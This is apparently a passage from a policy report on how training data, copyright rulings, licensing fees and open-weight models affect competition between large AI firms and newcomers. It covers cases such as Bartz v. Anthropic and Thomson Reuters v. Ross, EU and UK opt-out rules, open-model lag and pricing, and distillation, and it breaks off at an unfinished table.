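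Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014. Its language models now also rely on outside money, including a $152 million project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. Hanna Hajishirzi led both that project and Olmo until Microsoft hired her in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Microsoft also hired Ai2's former chief executive and former chief operating officer, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. These are heavy losses for an organisation that, by GeekWire's count, had about 200 staff. Ai2 has kept publishing since, but a large firm can evidently recruit the people who know best how to build an open model.

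Nvidia has commercial reasons to pay for open models, since it sells the processors that developers need to train and run them. It publishes Nemotron models along with datasets and training recipes. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) promotes the models to European customers, who can adapt them with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. In a press release for a later set of open models, Nvidia said the goal was American technology leadership.

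The Common Pile's more modest backers included the Mozilla Foundation, the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Canada's science research council, and some of the work took place at a US government laboratory. Switzerland's universities and national supercomputing centre built Apertus. None of these funders depends on selling access to a model, so they lose nothing by giving the data away. But they may have less reason than a company to keep paying for bigger training runs.

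### Whether open data helps the largest firms most

OpenAI and Google can download an open dataset as easily as a university can. A firm with a hundred times the university's computing power can train a larger model on the same text, test many more ways of filtering it and add its private data. Leading firms can also study how Ai2 built Dolma 3, but they don't publish their own methods. On this view, open data gives everyone a better starting point but doesn't narrow the largest firms' lead, and may widen it.

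Open datasets narrow the gap in web text even though everyone may use them, because they add less to a collection that is already large. A firm that has crawled the web for years will find few new pages in FineWeb, whereas a university without a crawler gets trillions of tokens it could not have collected itself. Likewise, a large public collection of scanned books would help Google least because Google has already scanned so many.

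The objection is stronger for text that nobody has used before, such as an archive that a library has just digitised. If the library released the archive openly, the firms with the most computing power would probably benefit most. But if it sold the archive to one of those firms, newcomers would get nothing.

Open data does not narrow the gap in computing power. Filtering web pages is cheap, as Dolma 3 showed, so training is the expensive part for a newcomer. Better public data still lowers that cost, as it did in Patel and Han's experiments. The leading firms benefit too, but a hospital or a small country may only need a model that is good enough for its purposes, and such a model gets cheaper whether or not the leaders stay ahead.

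Open data can also weaken the bargaining position of professional writers. Suppose a group of medical writers is negotiating a licence with an AI company when a university releases a large set of free medical textbooks. The company now needs the writers less and will offer them a lower price, although the writers had no say in the release. Volunteers who answer questions on Stack Exchange can unintentionally undercut professional authors in the same way.

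Whether open datasets can replace a private collection depends on the subject. Openly licensed research papers and code are plentiful, so their authors have little to sell. But the news sites in the Common Pile supply only about 60 million tokens, too few to replace the archive of a large newspaper. FineWeb is a greater threat to publishers because it can contain copies of the articles they want to license.

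But withdrawing the open datasets would not restore the writers' position. It would mainly hurt newcomers, as deleting pages from Common Crawl's archive would, and so reduce the number of potential buyers for licensed archives. Communities that publish for free can also charge for convenient access. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells large companies a service for using its content in bulk, while the articles remain free for everyone.

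## Do court rulings and licence fees favour the largest firms?

Requiring a licence for every copyrighted text in a training set would favour the largest firms, but no US court has required this. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted training on lawfully bought books but ruled against keeping a permanent library of pirated ones. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a start-up that had copied from the company it hoped to replace. The wider question was still unsettled on 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Lawsuits can also favour large firms whoever wins, because a start-up may run out of money before the judgment.

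### The four fair-use factors

A developer that copies protected text without permission in the United States usually relies on fair use. Judges weigh four factors, as set out by a law firm in Klehr's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work, with less protection for facts than for fiction
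- how much of the work the developer copied
- the effect on the work's value or its potential market

Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, or roughly, whether it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. There is no formula for combining the factors, so two judges can agree on the facts and still reach different results.

The market factor is the hardest to apply to training. An unlicensed copy deprives the owner of a fee only if the owner had a right to charge one, which is the point in dispute. Some judges therefore refuse to count lost training fees. Others ask whether a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop. On that view, each licence a large AI company buys is evidence of a market and weakens the fair-use defence of every developer that hasn't bought one.

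The US Copyright Office also left the question open in a May 2025 report, which concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

### Two rulings on books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without permission. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

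Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. He found the training highly transformative and therefore fair. He also allowed the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each printed book and merely replaced it with a digital copy for its own use. But he held that keeping pirated books in a permanent central library was not fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) makes this distinction in its headline. Alsup gave little weight to the authors' fear that Claude would help people produce a flood of rival books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. He also held that authors have no legal claim to a market in training licences.

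Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors whose books had been used to train its Llama models. He agreed that the training was highly transformative and that lost training fees do not count as market harm, but he took competition from AI-generated books much more seriously. A model that can produce endless romance novels or biographies might ruin the market for human ones without copying a sentence, and Chhabria thought this would often defeat a fair-use defence. The plaintiffs lost because they had offered almost no evidence of such harm. He also dismissed the warning that a duty to pay would halt the technology, reasoning that if the books were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

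Carrier and Slater point out that the judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria assessed Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, while Alsup doubted that any later use could excuse piracy. But Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

Neither decision binds other courts, and each concerns the facts of its own case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes. Authors with better evidence of lost sales could bring the same claim against Meta's next model and win.

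### What the Anthropic settlement cost

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library and settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had already trained, and it received no licence for future training.

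Carrier and Slater calculate that publishers and lawyers would receive more than 60 percent of the money, and that authors would generally get about $1,500 per book. They argue from this that lawsuits do little for individual writers. For a novelist with a small advance, though, $1,500 may be more than the book earned that year.

Anthropic's settlement cost far more than buying the books would have. Google's scanning cost at most about $25 a book. If a second-hand copy costs another $20, which is a guess, buying and scanning 480,000 books would cost about $22 million. Anthropic paid nearly 70 times as much. A well-funded newcomer can therefore build a lawful private collection for much less than Anthropic paid to settle over a pirated one, although 480,000 books would supply only about 50 billion tokens.

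Buying and scanning books does not work for open datasets. Alsup allowed the scanning partly because Anthropic kept the scans to itself. A university that bought the same books could not rely on his reasoning to publish the scans for others to train on. So each developer has to buy and scan its own copies, which leaves Google with its head start. Carrier and Slater add that authors would gain little, since a developer can buy each book second-hand or buy just one new copy.

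The risk of being sued is also more serious for small firms than for large ones. US courts can award at least $750 for most infringed works that the owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum rate, damages for 480,000 books would be $360 million. That would bankrupt a start-up with $100 million in the bank, while a firm worth hundreds of billions can copy first, settle later and keep the model.

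### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appellate decision on AI training and fair use concerned a much smaller company, Ross Intelligence, which three University of Toronto students founded to build a search engine for legal research. Users typed a question in ordinary language and received relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to use.

Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to train its search engine, which never showed headnotes to users. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based thousands of the questions on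 Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. In February 2025, reversing his own earlier decision, he found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them and that its use was not fair. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the result. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross's use was not fair because it used them for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

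The two courts disagreed about one factor. The table shows which side each factor favoured. It is based on Klehr's account of the trial ruling and the commentator Brinsa's close reading of the appeal in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

| Factor | Trial court, 2025 | Appeals court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
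| Amount copied | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

Ross argued that its purpose was different because it used the headnotes only inside a training process, whereas Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The appeals court looked at what the training was for, and considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

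Ross also relied on older cases in which courts had let software companies copy a rival's code to make compatible products. Those companies could not reach the unprotected parts of the software without copying the rest. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, but used the headnotes because they were quicker.

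That also decided whether Ross had used too much. Ross argued that it had used only a tiny share, 0.08 percent, of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The judges replied that this was still more than it needed, and that each headnote is a complete work.

Bibas had found two kinds of market harm: a threat to Westlaw's sales and an effect on a potential market for AI training data. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he considered the second kind sufficient even if Thomson Reuters had never used the headnotes for training. That conflicts with Alsup and Chhabria's view that lost training fees do not count. According to Brinsa, the appeals court decided the market factor on the simpler ground that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

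### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The Third Circuit noted in its opinion that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages rather than writing new text. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether a company may train a chatbot on news or novels. It also binds only federal courts within the circuit, and the largest pending cases are in New York and California.

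Lawyers are nevertheless already arguing about its reasoning. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) makes that case for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* suggests that lawyers may reuse the court's approach to fair use in other disputes. On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If a headnote must state a point of law accurately and briefly, its author has little choice of words. Broad copyright in such summaries could come close to ownership of the law.

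The court's focus on purpose could be harder on specialised newcomers than on the leading AI companies. A start-up that trains a medical search tool on the standard medical reference work, to replace that work, looks much like Ross. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that its product, which writes code, translates letters and tutors children, has a different purpose from any single book or newspaper in its training data. That argument is weaker where people use the chatbot instead of the source, as they may with news.

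The court's remark about necessity could matter too, because a chatbot developer can argue that nobody could train a large general model without copyrighted web pages. Rightsholders could point to models trained only on openly licensed text, such as the Comma models. Those models are small, and there is too little openly licensed text to train a much larger one, so developers have the stronger argument for now. But if open collections keep growing, developers could find it harder to defend copying as necessary.

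Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and lost the appeal five years later. Even if Ross had won, Thomson Reuters would have had one fewer competitor.

### The OpenAI cases

The next major test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling several lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft as a group, including one by The New York Times. OpenAI has asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) calls these cases the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the dispute. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues that training is fair use.

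In a brief opposing OpenAI's request, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose, that the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* decisions do not help OpenAI, and that knowingly using pirated sources should count heavily against fair use. Most important for newcomers, it says that a robust market in training licences already exists and that unlicensed training therefore causes harm the court can recognise.

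This argument is stronger in New York than in California because of *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). In that case, the federal appeals court in New York held that a company's photocopying of journal articles was not fair use, partly because the company could have bought a licence through a clearing house. If Stein applies the same reasoning to training, OpenAI's contracts with publishers could count against it. OpenAI can afford more such contracts, but a start-up that has never signed one would face the same rule with far less money.

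### Scraping claims outside copyright

Even a complete victory on fair use would not give AI developers access to every website, because fair use is a defence only to copyright claims. Site owners can also sue for breach of contract if a crawler's operator accepted their terms of service, or under computer-access laws if the crawler broke through a barrier.

In the *hiQ* case, the appeals court sided with hiQ on computer access, but the trial judge later found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

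Contract claims also have limits. In January 2024 a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not stop the scraping company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. In May 2024 Alsup dismissed similar claims by the social network X because he thought X was trying to create a private copyright over its users' posts. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 under contract and related state laws. It made no copyright claim, and could hardly have done so, since its users own what they write.

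A robots.txt file gives an owner little help in this respect. In the OpenAI litigation, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that ignoring its robots.txt file amounted to circumventing an access control, which US copyright law forbids. Judge Stein rejected the claim in December 2025 because such a file is only a request to crawlers to stay away and does not control access.

These rules matter most for platform data, which is often behind a login. Anyone who opens an account accepts the platform's terms, so the owner can forbid others to scrape posts that it uses itself. Ross ran into a similar problem. According to Brinsa, Ross tried to access Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after learning that this would violate Westlaw's terms, and one employee posed as a solo lawyer to ask about an account. The appeals court wrote that, to the extent good faith matters in fair use, this conduct counted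 against Ross.

### The opt-out rule in the European Union

EU law has no general fair-use defence, but the 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. The second covers anyone, including companies, unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form.

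The EU's AI Act builds on this rule. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model in the EU are meant to follow the opt-out rule even if they trained the model elsewhere.

A small developer can follow an opt-out rule much more easily than a duty to license. It can skip the pages whose owners object and use the rest without finding or paying anyone, as the makers of Apertus did. However, the directive lets developers keep their copies for as long as they need them for mining, and it has no rule for owners who opt out later. A firm that copied a site in 2020 may therefore be able to keep text that a newcomer could not collect today. The Apertus team voluntarily deleted pages from its old crawls when their owners had since opted out.

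The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets of links to images, in Germany for copying one of his pictures while preparing a dataset in 2021. The website that displayed the picture had forbidden automated copying in its terms of service. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION. It held that terms written in ordinary language did not count as a machine-readable opt-out by the technical standards of 2021. The ruling helps people who compile open datasets, but perhaps only for copies made before software could interpret such terms.

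A month earlier, a regional court in Munich had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs. It held that lyrics stored in a model's weights are copies and that the mining exception does not cover them. If higher courts adopt this view, developers of open-weight models will face an extra risk, because publishing weights that contain copies could count as distributing them. A firm that keeps its weights on its own servers would avoid this extra risk.

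The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on how to interpret the directive. In 2025, a Hungarian court hearing a case brought by a news publisher asked it whether the mining exception covers the training of Google's chatbot.

### The change of course in Britain

Britain permits text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception, much like the EU's rule, that would have covered commercial training unless owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. Only 3 percent of respondents to the government's online survey supported its preferred option, while 88 percent wanted developers to obtain a licence in every case. These figures do not measure public opinion, because such consultations attract those with the most at stake. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer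 had a preferred option, which left the existing law in place.

A strict national rule may have little effect on companies that train their models elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any of the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected a further claim because the model did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. A week later, the Munich court decided nearly the opposite about song lyrics.

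Small companies can also train abroad by renting computers in another country. This is harder for a British university whose funding depends on using a national supercomputer. However, the old rule favours public research over commercial start-ups, because only researchers have an exception.

### The argument that licensing pulls up the ladder

Carrier and Slater argue that the leading firms grew by copying freely and that a duty to license would let them "pull up the ladder". They first point to the work of finding owners, since there is no official register of copyrighted works and each comment on a website belongs to the person who wrote it. The openly released datasets in the 2024 audit share about ten million web domains. If contacting each domain's owner took only $10 of staff time, a developer would spend $100 million before paying any licence fees.

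A large firm can afford such costs and also has other data to use, including what people post on its own services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that under mandatory licensing, only firms that have their own data or can afford to buy it could compete. *Copyright Kills Competition*, an EFF article reprinted by Techdirt, calls expensive licences a way for the largest companies to lock in their position.

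The sellers are concentrated as well. Getty claims to have 625 million images and other items, and Universal Music Group owns the publishing rights to more than five million songs. A market with a few large sellers and a few large buyers leaves little room for anyone else. Carrier and Slater doubt that individual artists would gain much from such a market. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when Stable Diffusion became popular, and it had trained the model on more than two billion images. If the artists had received the company's entire value, they would have got a one-time payment of about 50 cents per image.

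The EFF cites the music industry as a warning that licensing money may not reach creators. Google reportedly paid one record label more than $400 million, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 percent of its shares, but labels often failed to pass such gains on to musicians.

Copyright owners can also refuse to license their work. According to the EFF, Ross tried to license Westlaw's headnotes before the dispute, but Thomson Reuters refused. Getty asked a court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards introduced its own image generator. Carrier and Slater compare such cases with earlier conflicts over cable television and video recorders, in which US courts declined to let copyright owners block a new technology. In the Ross case, the court ruled for the copyright owner. A main reason Ross lost was that it planned to replace an established company, which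 Carrier and Slater would regard as healthy competition.

### How a fixed fee affects large and small buyers

A fixed licence fee takes up a larger share of a small firm's money than a large firm's. Suppose an archive costs $250 million for five years, or $50 million a year, which is about what News Corp reportedly charged OpenAI. A start-up with $100 million in capital would spend all of it on the licence in two years, with nothing left for staff or computers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it each year.

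This comparison sets one firm's savings against another's income, which exaggerates the contrast a little, because investors may give a promising start-up more money. It also assumes that everyone pays the same. A publisher could instead charge each buyer a share of its revenue:

| Buyer's annual revenue | Fixed fee of $50 million, as a share of revenue | Fee at 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 500% | $10,000 |
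| $1 billion | 5% | $1 million |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $50 million |

Publishers have a reason to offer small buyers a lower price. An extra copy of an archive costs almost nothing to deliver, so even $10,000 is better than no sale. But if lawyers and technical staff cost $50,000 per contract, the publisher would lose money on that sale and would probably turn it down. Price lists and standard contracts would reduce these costs. A publisher may also worry that a large buyer will demand the same discount, or that a small one will pass the archive on.

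The example also leaves out the start-up's alternatives: it could license a smaller archive, buy access only to current articles, or do without. Excluding newspapers had hardly any measurable effect on the small models that Fan and colleagues trained, although larger models might lose more. A start-up therefore does not have to pay $50 million for one archive to enter the industry. The fee becomes prohibitive only if a developer needs many archives, or if the law requires a licence for everything.

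### The case for paying

Supporters of licensing reply that data is an ordinary cost of business. AI developers pay for processors, electricity and engineers, and nobody proposes that start-ups should get those for free. On this view, a company that cannot afford data has a funding problem that writers should not have to solve. The existing contracts show that buyers and sellers can agree on a price, a point the Copyright Alliance also makes in its brief.

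The comparison with processors is only partly convincing. A developer with a small model can buy fewer processors, and can usually rent them elsewhere if one supplier refuses to sell. An archive has a single owner, who may refuse to sell only part of it and may compete with the buyer. Having a single owner matters little for general web text, where one page can often replace another, but it can determine whether a specialised reference work like Westlaw has any competitor.

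A second reply is that free copying also favours the largest firms. They have the computing power to get more out of the same text, and they can use a small publisher's articles to draw away its readers. Payment would at least transfer some of the proceeds to the people who wrote the text. This is a fair point about who benefits, but it does not show that newcomers would be better off paying, because a start-up may be unable to train a model without free text.

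Payment can also be justified on grounds other than competition. Copyright exists partly to make writing worth the effort, and if AI companies use chatbots to draw readers away from a newspaper without paying it, there may be less reporting for anyone to train on. Carrier and Slater accept that creators need support but would provide it through labour law, and they would use antitrust law against abuses by the largest companies. Neither measure would pay a publisher for an article that a chatbot has replaced.

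How much a court ruling would favour the largest firms depends on how broad it is. A ban on pirated books would mean that a newcomer had to pay to buy and scan copies. If rights holders could opt out, the newcomer would lose some text, though so far that loss seems small. A duty to get permission for every page would exclude nearly everyone, including the non-profit groups that publish open datasets, since a licence to train a private model would not normally allow the buyer to give the text away. Firms that had trained models before the duty took effect could keep selling them, unless it also applied to existing models.

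## Do open weights reduce the advantage that data gives?

Open weights give newcomers much of the benefit of data they could never have collected, but not the data itself. Open models usually trail the leading closed ones by a few months, and a newcomer that builds on them depends on their developer, today most often a Chinese company, to keep publishing new weights.

### What a newcomer gains and still lacks

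A newcomer that downloads a model's weights benefits from all the data the model's developer licensed, commissioned or collected before sites blocked scrapers. It also saves the cost of pretraining. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Training it probably took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the model database of the research institute Epoch AI. That is close to what Apertus 70B needed on a national supercomputer. A university that downloads Kimi K2.5 can start with fine-tuning, which takes far less text and computing.

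A company that uses an open model does not need its own processors, because it can pay a hosting company to run the model. Nagle and Yue (2025) describe this market, which includes hosts such as Groq and Together AI, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Several hosts can offer the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Open weights also help companies gather usage data, because a company can build a product on a downloaded model, attract users and begin to record how they use it.

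A newcomer that builds on open weights can't reconstruct the training data from them, so it can't remove a disputed book and retrain the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. The model also lacks information more recent than its training text. The newcomer can train it further on recent articles or let it look them up, but has to get those articles from the same publishers that block crawlers.

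### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

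The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Closed models may have reached each score before their developers released them.

Other measurements show a similar or longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several from 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the British government's AI institute.

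| What the test measures | Published | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
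| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because the leading models improve quickly. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

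Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models on tasks that resemble a public test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran many tests themselves for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Mozilla cites a test in which models must find several facts in a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open model, scored 41 percent.

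It is less clear whether open models are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models match each new type of closed model in about half the time they needed for the previous type. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced long written reasoning in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, an early model for agents. But by then the closed models had improved again. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which suggests that the gap is fairly steady.

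None of these measurements isolates the effect of data. The lag also reflects differences in computing power and methods, and several of the strongest open models come from large companies with their own platforms, such as Alibaba and Amazon. The short lag shows how good a model a newcomer can download, but not whether the newcomer could have trained such a model on public data.

### Prices, use and revenue

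Open models are usually much cheaper. The Chinese company Zhipu charges $4.40 per million tokens of output from GLM-5.2, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, as the news site ifeng reports in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in one test of web page design. The discount is smaller for the strongest open models. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 percent as much.

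The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that open models account for 20 percent of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4 percent of revenue. It credits Mozilla's report, but Mozilla announced the same revenue figure and put usage at "roughly a third". The OSI's numbers probably describe 2025, because they are almost identical to what Nagle and Yue found for that year.

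Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports that from May to September 2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models 23 cents.

The low revenue share follows largely from the low price. If open models supply 20 percent of tokens at a sixth of the closed price, the price ratio Nagle and Yue report, they earn $3.33 ($20 ÷ 6) for every $80 that closed models earn, or 4 percent of total revenue. Open models can therefore be useful to many people despite their low revenue share, with customers keeping most of the benefit as savings.

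The use of open models has grown quickly since. Vercel runs a similar service for software developers, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open models rose from 11 percent of tokens in April 2026 to 29 percent in June, while accounting for under 4 percent of spending. A month later, Vercel reported that their share of spending had more than doubled to 8.6 percent in July. They reached a record 62 percent of tokens on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that month had open weights.

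These services attract customers who like to switch between models, so their usage figures overstate open models' share of the whole market. The figures exclude subscriptions to ChatGPT and similar products, and most of the leading firms' direct business with customers. On the other hand, they also exclude everyone who runs an open model on their own computers.

If customers had chosen on price and test scores alone, many more would have switched to open models in 2025. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where a customer paid for a closed model although a cheaper open one scored higher. Replacing the closed model in every such case would have saved about $24.8 billion across the market that year. This rough figure is extrapolated from one small service and ignores the cost of switching. Customers may also have had good reasons to stay with closed models that the tests don't measure, such as reliability,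 security or distrust of foreign models, and the study can't separate these reasons.

In Mozilla's survey, 79 percent of professional developers used open models, but only 51 percent had put one into a finished product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Asked about difficulties, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure and 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance. Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. A start-up with free weights may therefore still lose customers to a firm that offers a more convenient service.

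Low revenue is a problem for whoever trains the next open model. The OSI warns that the makers of widely used models may lack the money to sustain them. DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, more than doubling its charge for output, and Mozilla calls this the first increase in an open model's list price. But a developer that has already published its weights under a licence that permits hosting can't raise its price very far, because other hosts can undercut it.

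### Dependence on a few developers

Most of the leading open models now come from China. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models by downloads, adaptations, use and performance. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. In August 2026, seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten were Chinese.

In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters were adaptations or converted copies of Chinese models, according to a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The news site Wallstreetcn summarised the report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The same report shows that 1.5 percent of Hugging Face's model pages received 99.2 percent of all downloads.

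The number of adaptations is less certain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that developers had made more than 300,000 from its Qwen models, while ifeng, citing Hugging Face data, reported more than 170,000. Either way, Qwen is the most popular starting point. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that adaptations were increasingly concentrated on five organisations' models in 2025, although many more organisations had begun to publish models.

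Developers can stop publishing weights at any time, and some partly have. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open models were the way forward, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Four months later it published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card, and promised more (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push*, 2026). Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, while publishing smaller ones. If other companies do the same, newcomers will still get free models, but not the best ones.

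Some companies have moved towards open models instead. The Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, and OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. The US start-up Thinking Machines Lab released the large open model Inkling in July 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

A developer that stops publishing can't take back the weights people have already downloaded. A newcomer can use and adapt those weights indefinitely, but they will fall behind newer models. If the leaders keep their current pace and nobody publishes a better model, one that is three months behind today will be fifteen months behind in a year. The newcomer would then have to train its own model and would face the data problem it had avoided.

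### Distillation

Some developers benefit from a closed model's data through distillation. They send the model many questions and train their own models on its answers, which draw on what it has learned, including from private data. The leading firms' terms of service forbid customers from building competing models this way.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its model R1, OpenAI accused it of breaking this rule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's answers. The article cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens this way.

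Outsiders can seldom check such accusations, because only the accuser has the records of who asked its model what. A model's resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence, since crawlers also collect the large amount of ChatGPT text that people have copied onto the web. Published accounts of R1 also differ. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes DeepSeek's models as built on proprietary Western systems. OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology, says R1 drew on existing open models, including Meta's Llama 2, and regards this as normal open-source practice.

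Distillation needs little text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's training mix. Even at Claude Fable 5's list price, 4 billion tokens of output would cost $200,000, and 100 billion would cost $5 million. By comparison, Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year for its archive.

The result depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek itself used R1's answers to train several sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows these models' percentage scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

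| Model | AIME | GPQA |
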